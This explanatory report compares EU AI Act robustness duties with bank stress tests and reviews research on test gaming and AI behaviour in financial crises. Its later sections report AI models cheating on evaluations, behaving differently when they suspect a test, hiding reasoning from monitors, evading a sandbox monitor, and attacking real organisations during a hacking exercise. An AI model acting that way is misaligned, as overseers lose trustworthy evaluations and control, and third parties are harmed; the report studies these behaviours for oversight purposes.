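The provider would also have to report a serious incident to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A ten-hour blackout might not qualify, because engineers do reverse it, but it would still count if it led to a death or to serious harm to health or property. The provider then has to add the new danger to its risk analysis. After April 2025, it would be hard for any provider of grid software to call this kind of blackout unforeseeable. The duty to test thus grows after each disaster, much as stressed value-at-risk improves after each financial crisis.

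The electricity industry already has material for better tests. Under a separate EU regulation from 2019, grid operators and governments write scenarios for electricity crises, but the AI Act doesn't require software providers to test against them. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including electricity, no outside body has to check the tests either. The provider assesses its own compliance before it sells the system, although authorities can ask to see the evidence later.

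### The new timetable

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. This entered into force on 27 July, just six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates:

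- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the grid software
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own EU safety rules

Systems on the market before these dates will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A grid operator that buys its software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the requirements applying.

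The rules were delayed partly because technical standards were late. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in standards and in setting up national authorities made the burden on companies heavier than expected. The European Commission originally proposed that the rules for stand-alone systems start six months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that telecoms companies wanted a full year after the standards were in place, while the consumer organisation BEUC was concerned about the delay. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the rules will start even if there is still no standard for robustness.

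### The missing standard

EU product laws often state a general goal and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in ten areas by 31 August 2025. The standards should include "objectively verifiable criteria" and testing methods where applicable. The instructions on accuracy call for tools to measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels" where justified. The instructions on robustness require only that the standards cover everything in the relevant paragraph of Article 15.

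Work on the standards fell far behind schedule. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286, on quality management, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. A company can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, but it does not replace a standard that specifies how robust a system has to be.

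At the end of 2025, the plan was still to write a joint standard on accuracy and robustness, and AESIA expected it to become the main basis for assessing both. By July 2026, the joint standard was no longer on the list of major standards in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Robustness now has its own project. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry from the German standards institute DIN, gives the project's starting date as 4 August 2026, almost a year after the full set of standards was due, and lists no draft. DIN's separate entry for accuracy gives the same starting date.

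The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It includes examples of hazards and risk scenarios in an annex marked "informative", so using them is optional. An international draft from ISO/IEC explains how to assess the robustness of neural networks with statistical methods, which could help providers measure robustness, but how much a grid or a hospital needs is a separate decision.

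None of these documents gives providers a common severity level or a compulsory test scenario. Standards are also unlikely to require the newest search methods, such as those engineers use to find aircraft near-collisions, because the Commission's request defines "state of the art" as accepted good practice. That need not include research that is still experimental.

### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act regulates it differently. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most capable models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations falls into this group unless its developer can show that it shouldn't. Under Article 55, the developer has to:

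- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against attack

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer first identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, and the Code's examples include risks to critical infrastructure and economic security. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

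The developer compares the result with acceptance criteria it set itself, leaving a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must take further measures, such as restricting the model or not releasing it. Outside evaluators normally take part. If the model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to send a first report.

This process resembles a reverse stress test, but it mainly addresses what a capable model could do or help someone do. It is much less useful for assessing whether the same model would give millions of people sound advice during a bank run. Tamponi and colleagues find that the Code specifies robustness as poorly as the Act does. The evaluations may also be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested.

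Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show another way that it complies.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce it only since 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

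The 2026 amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. The office can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. But a general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so its provider doesn't have to comply with Articles 9 and 15. When frightened savers ask a chatbot whether to withdraw their money, the Act covers the quality of its advice mainly if the developer has identified such advice as a systemic risk.

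### Banks under the Act

A bank counts as a provider if it builds its own high-risk system, such as one that judges whether people can afford a loan. The mortgage assistant in the previous section would probably not be high-risk, as long as it only answers questions about existing accounts.

Under Article 17, a bank that follows the EU's existing, detailed rules on internal governance counts as having most of the quality management system that other providers must set up. It still has to meet the requirements for risk management under Article 9, monitoring after release, and reporting serious incidents. It can combine its Article 9 work with its existing risk procedures, and keep the technical documents and logs with its other financial records. In most cases its financial supervisor will also enforce the Act's rules on its credit systems.

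This saves the bank from running two sets of committees and files. But the concession covers only governance, so the credit system still has to meet Article 15. The London Whale case showed that formal governance doesn't guarantee a sound model.

### A bank stress test without the supervisor

Compared with a bank stress test, the Act leaves much more to the company under test.

| | Large banks | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk |
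|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The supervisor publishes one for all banks | The provider identifies foreseeable risks | The developer writes its own |
| Pass mark | A public capital requirement | The provider sets its own thresholds | The developer sets its own acceptance criteria |
| Comparable results | Published for each bank | None required | None required |
| Buffer | Capital that absorbs losses from any cause | A backup is one option | None required |
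| Power to act | Supervisors can limit dividends and order banks to raise capital | National authorities can order a system's withdrawal | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

Supporters of broad duties argue that no single test could suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that controls a power station. In its request for standards, the Commission says that technology-neutral, performance-based standards help companies, especially small ones, compete on equal terms. Detailed tests also go out of date, and Tamponi and colleagues, who criticize the present approach, acknowledge that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. A duty to be "as resilient as possible" can still apply to systems that nobody had imagined in 2024.

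The critics reply that authorities can't really check such a duty. An inspector can confirm that a provider met its own 99.9% threshold, but has no official figure for judging whether 99.9% was enough. Two providers could test similar grid software against very different failures and both declare compliance. Tamponi and colleagues fear that general standards will leave so much room for interpretation that compliance becomes superficial. They propose a common standard for principles and terms, more detailed standards for each field, and a shared collection of test methods that companies and standards bodies keep up to date.

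The critics are right that Article 15 lacks detail, but their argument supports adding technical standards beneath the Act more than rewriting the article. For electricity, much of this work could be done quickly because grid engineers already have simulators, crisis scenarios and physical limits on voltage and frequency. A standard could require every provider to test its system against the same set of severe failures and publish the results. These tests would still miss an entirely new kind of blackout, just as bank scenarios did not cover the pandemic, but they would show which systems fail under conditions the industry already fears.

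General-purpose models have no equivalent of a voltage limit. The Commission could still use its new power to evaluate them to test several developers' models on the same hypothetical emergency and compare the answers, though the Act doesn't require this.

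## When the tested party can anticipate the test

If every company faces the same published test, outsiders can compare the results, but the companies also know what to prepare for. A bank that knows which loans will worsen its test result can sell some of them beforehand and buy similar ones afterwards. An AI model may have learned the questions during training, or may recognise that it is being tested. In either case, a good result is weaker evidence of how the bank or the model would perform in a real crisis.

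### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

For years the Federal Reserve told banks only part of how its stress-test models worked. Its 2019 notice, *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models*, added detail but did not disclose the models in full. The Fed released the scenario each February, when banks could no longer change the end-of-December balance sheets used in the test.

Several industry groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. In its *Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, objects that the Federal Reserve linked the test directly to capital requirements in 2020 without letting the public comment on the models or scenarios. American agencies normally have to invite comments before imposing a rule. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with the critics. According to the ABA Banking Journal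 (2025), she complained of limited transparency, volatile results and the lack of a meaningful appeals process.

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board published its models and the draft scenario for the 2026 test, and proposed making such disclosure routine in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). The final scenario was substantially similar to the draft, according to Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026). Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026) reports that the Board adopted the new process, including a yearly request for comments, on 30 September 2026. Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, so a bank will gain less by protecting itself against a single shock.

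One argument for disclosure is fairness. If an error in a model forces a bank to hold billions in extra capital, the bank should be able to find and contest the error. Publication also lets outsiders subject the Federal Reserve's models to effective challenge, which supervisors have long asked banks to arrange for their own models.

Another argument is that requirements will become steadier. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to cut their year-to-year volatility by about half without materially changing the overall level, 鲍 reports. But averaging each bank's last two results could achieve this without any disclosure. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three successive results, the average changes from one year to the next by:

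(x₃ + x₂) ÷ 2 − (x₂ + x₁) ÷ 2 = (x₃ − x₁) ÷ 2

If the results vary randomly around a steady level, averaging each result with the previous one halves the typical change from one published figure to the next. Volatility is therefore a good reason to average the results, but not to publish the models.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, gives ten reasons for opposing the proposals, the main one being that banks would game the test. Suppose a published model uses a loss rate of 3% for office loans and 4% for apartment loans, while a bank's own analysts expect 6% and 4%. If the bank moves $10 billion from apartment loans to office loans, its loss in the test falls by $100 million, but the loss its analysts expect rises by $200 million. Barr also expects banks to make their balance sheets look safer for the test and to buy hedges that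 they couldn't maintain in a real crisis.

If many banks do this, they will crowd into the assets the models treat most leniently, and they may invest less in their own risk analysis. Barr warns of a "model monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same view of risk and nobody notices the risks it leaves out.

Barr also fears that banks will comment on models that overstate losses and keep quiet about those that understate them. The new models for credit, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its income model to offset most of this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies partly on the industry's estimates.

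These are predictions. By Barr's account, the proposal admitted that gaming would increase but didn't try to measure how much.

Barr's alternative was to stop basing capital requirements on stress test results, according to Bloomberg's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Supervisors could then change the test freely. Banking Dive reports that he acknowledged capital levels would fit each bank less closely and suggested individual requirements to compensate. The Bank Policy Institute replied that this would abandon the move towards transparency. Banks most want to see the models when those models determine how much capital they must hold, so Barr's plan would weaken that demand. But they would probably also want to know how supervisors set the individual requirements.

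### How banks have responded to tests

Banks could anticipate their stress test results long before the Federal Reserve published its models. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2016) found that the losses projected for banks in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those projected for the same banks in 2014, so a bank could learn a lot about its next result from its last one.

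*An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) compares tested banks with untested ones to look for temporary adjustments. Tested banks raised their capital ratios more than untested banks did in the quarter from which the test started, and the difference later reversed, which is the pattern window dressing would produce.

Other responses reduced risk, at least at the tested banks. In *Stress tests and small business lending* (2020), Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues found that the banks most affected by the tests cut their lending to small businesses and charged higher interest, mainly to risky borrowers. Total lending did not fall, apparently because smaller banks took over some of the lending, so part of the risk moved to banks that the tests don't cover.

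In European stress tests, banks estimate their own losses using methods that supervisors set and check, so they can change the results by adjusting their models. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. It estimated how each bank's projected credit losses would have changed if only the scenario had changed and the bank had kept its old model. Model changes reduced projected losses the most at the banks facing the largest increases.

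The same incentive exists outside stress tests. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studies German banks that used their own models to set capital requirements. The banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans made under this system defaulted more often than loans made under the older, fixed rules, yet required less capital.

None of these studies measures the effect of publishing the full models, and the 2026 test can't settle the question either. According to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026), the fall in capital was the smallest since 2020. The large banks then paid record sums to shareholders, which could reflect either the thinner voluntary buffers that Barr predicted or high profits. Banks also had little time to prepare, because the test used their trading positions from 17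 October 2025, a week before the draft scenario appeared, and they had only about ten weeks to change their loans.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on internet text, some of which contains published test questions and their answers, so a model may answer from memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little difference.

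A model with internet access can also search for a test's answers while taking it, as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did on a web research benchmark. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every capability evaluation the institute ran. A pass may therefore show only that the model found a weakness in the test.

Leakage would be a serious problem for any published test of how AI behaves in an emergency. A bank that raises capital to prepare for a published recession scenario is also safer in other recessions, but a model that has memorised good answers about one emergency may be no better at handling a different one.

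### Evaluation awareness

Even if the questions are new, a model may detect that it is being tested. A bank can change its balance sheet between tests, but if the supervisor tests it as of a date that has already passed, the bank can't rearrange its holdings for the test. Choosing a date doesn't hold a model's behaviour fixed, because the model can behave differently from one prompt to the next within the same test.

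Similarly, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends (from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026, a Chinese news report on the findings).

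A model that considers whether it is being tested may dismiss the idea, or believe it and behave no differently. Anthropic's audits used a stricter measure, counting only cases where awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Its objection is that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

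Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test runs but only 5% of real cases. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 20% of the time when it isn't. Testers would see misbehaviour in 1.8% of runs, and users would see it in 19% of cases. If suspicion didn't affect the model's behaviour, the two rates would be equal, even though the model is suspicious far more often in tests.

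Testers could look only at runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but 1,000 runs would contain only 40 of these. Even if the model failed in none of the 40, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 7.5% by the 3/n rule. Those runs may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers have measured the effect directly by telling a model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. When one added sentence said that the setting belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

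In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, while telling it a false purpose worsened them.

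The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the model may have responded more to the purpose of the test than to being tested. If so, a model's score partly reflects its guess about what the testers want, and the score can be too low as well as too high.

### Mistaking an emergency for a test

A model may also treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

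Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The model's stated belief that nobody was real is therefore a poor excuse, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault.

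Real emergencies share features with simulated ones, such as high stakes, urgency and events that the model has rarely met, so a model might suspect a test in either, though the incident took place inside a test and gave the model some reason for suspicion that it wouldn't have in a hospital or a bank. If a model suspected a test during a real bank run, it might be more careful than usual, or it might treat the consequences as imaginary. The 96% figure can't show which, but it does show that good behaviour in such a test isn't enough to establish how the model would act when it believes the situation is real.

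### Secret and varied tests

Keeping questions secret, or writing new ones for each test, prevents a model from answering from memory. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this can remove an error of several percentage points. These measures do much less about evaluation awareness, because the questions still look like test questions.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own work, in fresh sessions, and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It correctly labelled about 99% or more of the records from ordinary tests, including two test sets that OpenAI had not published. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording.

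Keeping scenarios secret conflicts with banks' right to challenge their results, and varying the scenarios makes results harder to compare from year to year. But a supervisor can publish the scenario and still prevent last-minute changes by testing positions from an earlier date, as the Federal Reserve did with trading positions in 2026. Using an earlier date doesn't stop a bank from slowly building up assets whose risk the published models underestimate.

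### Realistic tests

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI make a test realistic by reusing real conversations. They take a conversation with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next reply. They count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour and use that to forecast how often it will occur in real use. The table shows how the method affected evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2.

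| | Real use | Simulated use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

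Regulators and other outsiders don't have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public collections. With one such collection, the average error was a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data.

This is the most convincing remedy for evaluation awareness so far, but it relies on copying ordinary use. Williams and colleagues note that world events can change what people ask, and that the method will probably miss very rare failures. Conversations from a calm month won't include a bank run, and if a tester writes one in, the result may again look artificial to the model.

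### Monitoring in use

Researchers discovered Volkswagen's deception by measuring emissions on the road. Monitoring a language model in use has the same advantage, since it records what the model does with real requests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines such monitoring with fixed tests and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

Monitoring is becoming less reliable. AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that under the weakest protection, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Anthropic's safeguards were off, and the 45% figure excludes the many runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts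 that required the most complex actions.

A model can also respond to the monitor itself. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when they knew they were being monitored. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to find out why a model did something, so telling the model about the monitor may make the monitor less useful.

Monitoring provides no evidence about a new kind of crisis until the crisis has begun. If a chatbot starts giving thousands of savers dangerous advice, detecting the problem within an hour will still be too late for the people who have already acted on the advice.

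## Tests of how AI behaves in financial stress

Researchers and central banks have studied how AI behaved in the 2020 pandemic and in simulated crises. They are investigating whether the financial system can withstand harm caused by AI and whether an AI system does its own job well in a crisis. People often confuse these two questions, but the answers can differ. A bank might survive an attack by criminals using AI while its chatbot gives customers terrible advice. A trading program might save its owner money by selling early but help crash the market.

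### Machine learning in the pandemic

In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of the British banks surveyed reported that the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, who published the results in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (2020), thought the likely cause was sudden changes in the economy, such as rising unemployment and the spread of mortgage payment holidays. Banks had to recalibrate both these models and older kinds, which means estimating their parameters again with new data.

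A credit model may have learned that borrowers who lose their income soon miss a payment. In 2020, lenders offered payment holidays, which let such borrowers pause their payments without having a missed one recorded, so people in serious financial trouble could appear creditworthy in the data. But government support also kept many borrowers paying, so a model fitted to earlier recessions could just as easily be too pessimistic.

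The survey is evidence about how AI performs in a crisis that was absent from every model's training data. But it counted the banks that had noticed a problem and did not measure the size of the errors. Some of the other banks may have had problems they hadn't noticed yet, because payment holidays delayed the defaults that would have exposed a bad forecast. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, have continued to survey the industry's use of AI, most recently for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). There is no comparable record for language models.

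### A herding experiment with AI traders

Supervisors worry about herding, in which traders ignore their own information and follow the crowd, because it can inflate bubbles and deepen crashes. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested four language models for it. Both economists work in the Federal Reserve System. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals and published in 2009:

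1. An asset is worth 50 unless something has happened to change its value, in which case it is worth either 0 or 100.
2. If something has happened, nearly every trader receives a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0. The signal is right 70% of the time.
3. In each of eight rounds, the traders see the price and the earlier trades, and say what they would do with each signal. One of them then trades, and the price adjusts.

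| Decision | Professionals | Language models | Models told to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 17% | 0% | 0% |

With the ordinary instructions, the models herded less than the professionals, partly because they made a mistake. In one round the price was 62, after four traders had bought, one had sold and one had not traded. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that a blue signal meant a 30% chance of 100, and therefore an expected value of 30, so it would sell. It left out the earlier trades. Each purchase suggests that another trader saw a white signal, and multiplies the odds of a value of 100 by about 2.26. Three more purchases than sales take the odds from even to about 11.5 to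 1. A blue signal cuts them to about 5 to 1, which still gives an expected value of 83, so a trader who wanted to make money would have bought at 62.

When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models used the earlier trades and often ignored their own signals. Developers of trading agents will probably give them a similar instruction, so the last column may be the better guide to real use. This kind of herding isn't always harmful, since it can move prices closer to an asset's true value.

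The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When red stood for good news and green for bad, they bought on bad news and sold on good in 25% of their decisions, compared with none when the colours had their usual meanings.

The 2009 study may have been in the models' training data, but there is little sign that it helped them, because knowing the theory behind the experiment would have corrected their mistake. The experiment also contains no crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more under stress. Four models also cannot represent all the others. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which put language models into a small laboratory market for fifty periods, found that they traded very differently from one another.

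### An AI agent managing payments

Banks send each other large payments throughout the day. A cash manager at each bank decides how much money to set aside for these payments and which to send first. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements study, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) gave this job to OpenAI's o3 model. They described three situations to the model in a few sentences each and ran each one ten times.

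| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, and a possible urgent $10 payment next | Hold both small payments | 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, a 90% chance of receiving $2, and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 |
| Money to set aside for a $5 payment and a likely urgent $10 payment, with a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of two periods | Set aside $5 | 8 |

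Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management. The answers in their tests were mostly sensible, but two show what might go wrong in a crisis.

In the first situation, the model held back both payments in all ten runs even when the chance of an urgent payment was only 0.5%. This protects the bank but delays money that other banks need to make their own payments. If every bank's agent were this cautious, payments could stop almost completely. The study tested one agent at a time and left interactions between agents to later work.

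In the third, the model estimated a 0.045% risk of having to borrow because it assumed this would happen only if both incoming payments failed to arrive. One missing payment would be enough. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one payment fails and the urgent payment is also needed is about 1.8%, 40 times the model's estimate. Setting aside $5 was still reasonable at the costs in the example, but a bank that relied on the model's estimate would greatly underestimate its risk.

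The situations were invented, so the model could not have looked up the outcomes, although its training data probably included plenty of general advice about keeping cash in reserve. The prompt included all the probabilities, whereas a real cash manager in a crisis has to judge whether a payment that normally arrives 99% of the time will arrive today.

### Bank runs among language models

A bank run is a coordination problem. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so if many customers withdraw at once, it has to sell assets at a discount and may go from sound to insolvent within a day. Each customer is safer withdrawing early if the others are about to withdraw.

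Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all played by the same language model. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to decide at random whether they withdrew. The depositors could see the bank's finances from the previous round but could not talk to each other. Seven models were tested in five runs each, and the bank failed in 27 of the 35 runs (77%). In a second game, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a company, and the company defaulted in 83% of runs.

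Four of the models let the bank fail in every run, while the DeepSeek model kept it open in all five. But the same DeepSeek model let the company default in all five runs of the lending game, so good behaviour in one kind of test did not guarantee it in another.

The 77% is not a forecast for real banks, because Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which the bank would survive if depositors cooperated but would probably fail if they didn't. They also had no human players for comparison. When they strengthened the bank's finances and repeated the test with four of the models, the bank still failed in 17 of 20 runs.

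Letting depositors form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing cut the bank's failure rate from 77% to 26%. Paying depositors to stay cut it only to 46%. The promised payments added to the bank's debts, and fewer depositors committed early enough to reassure the rest.

A depositor's agent that withdraws first may be doing exactly what its owner wants, so this experiment tests whether the system can withstand AI. The bank was fictional, but the game follows a famous 1983 economic model. Language models are all trained on text about bank runs, which may make an agent more likely to withdraw early.

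Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, instead use a language model to imitate human depositors who read each other's posts on social media. In a scenario based on March 2023, their simulation reproduced the order in which Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic failed. This is weak evidence that the model imitates depositors accurately, because the researchers built the scenario with data from the crisis, and a language model trained on later news could have learned which bank failed first.

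### Fake headlines and flash crashes

Memory of past events can make a model look much more perceptive than it is. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama, and American share prices briefly fell. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed this message to three language models that each held 300 shares. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in only 28% of its decisions, and when it didn't sell, it usually mentioned the hack or called the message a hoax. When they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of its decisions. A test with only the original wording would have suggested that the model could recognise false news.

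OpenAI's model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did better on this message and nearly always held its shares, usually because the report needed confirmation. But it sold in 77% of cases after a newly invented, unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. The Google and DeepSeek models sold every time, and all three usually sold everything they had.

These results show how well a single AI system performs. To find out what many such systems would do to a market, Wang and Saxena simulated up to 800 traders that bought and sold as often as the models had in the same conditions. Each trader made a decision every four minutes. With 100 traders based on the DeepSeek model, the invented headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 traders, it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300, in every run.

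The traders could also worsen a crash that began for another reason. A large sale that would have pushed the price down by 9.2% led to a fall of 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek traders were in the market, because they sold as the price dropped. Traders based on OpenAI's model made no difference, since a falling price alone never led them to sell.

The simulated market was small. At $100 a share, 400 traders with 300 shares each own $12 million of stock, and selling that amount over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The same sale would lower a large company's share price much less. But there are also many more real AI traders. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026.

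### Will AI make crises faster?

*AI financial crises* (2024), by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada, argues that AI can speed up financial crises. In a crisis, a bank or fund has to decide whether to hold its investments or get out, and if others are getting out, it is better to be first. People need time to collect information, hold meetings and approve the decision. AI can do much of this almost instantly, so a crisis that used to develop over days or weeks might take minutes or hours. If many firms use similar models and data, they are also likely to make the same decision at the same time.

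*AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) treats AI as a rational agent that maximises a goal. Selling first may be the right choice for such an agent, so this argument doesn't depend on AI making mistakes. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI's speed could also calm markets after a small shock, because AI would quickly buy assets that had become too cheap.

Hansen and Lee found that AI traders herded less than people under ordinary instructions, but herded heavily when they tried to maximise profit, as Danielsson expects AI to do. This second result weakens the case that AI traders would herd less than people. A better reason to expect less herding is that models differ, as the bank-run and market simulations show. Firms using several different models would be less likely to sell at the same moment, although a headline as alarming as the one about the company's accounts may lead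 all the models to sell.

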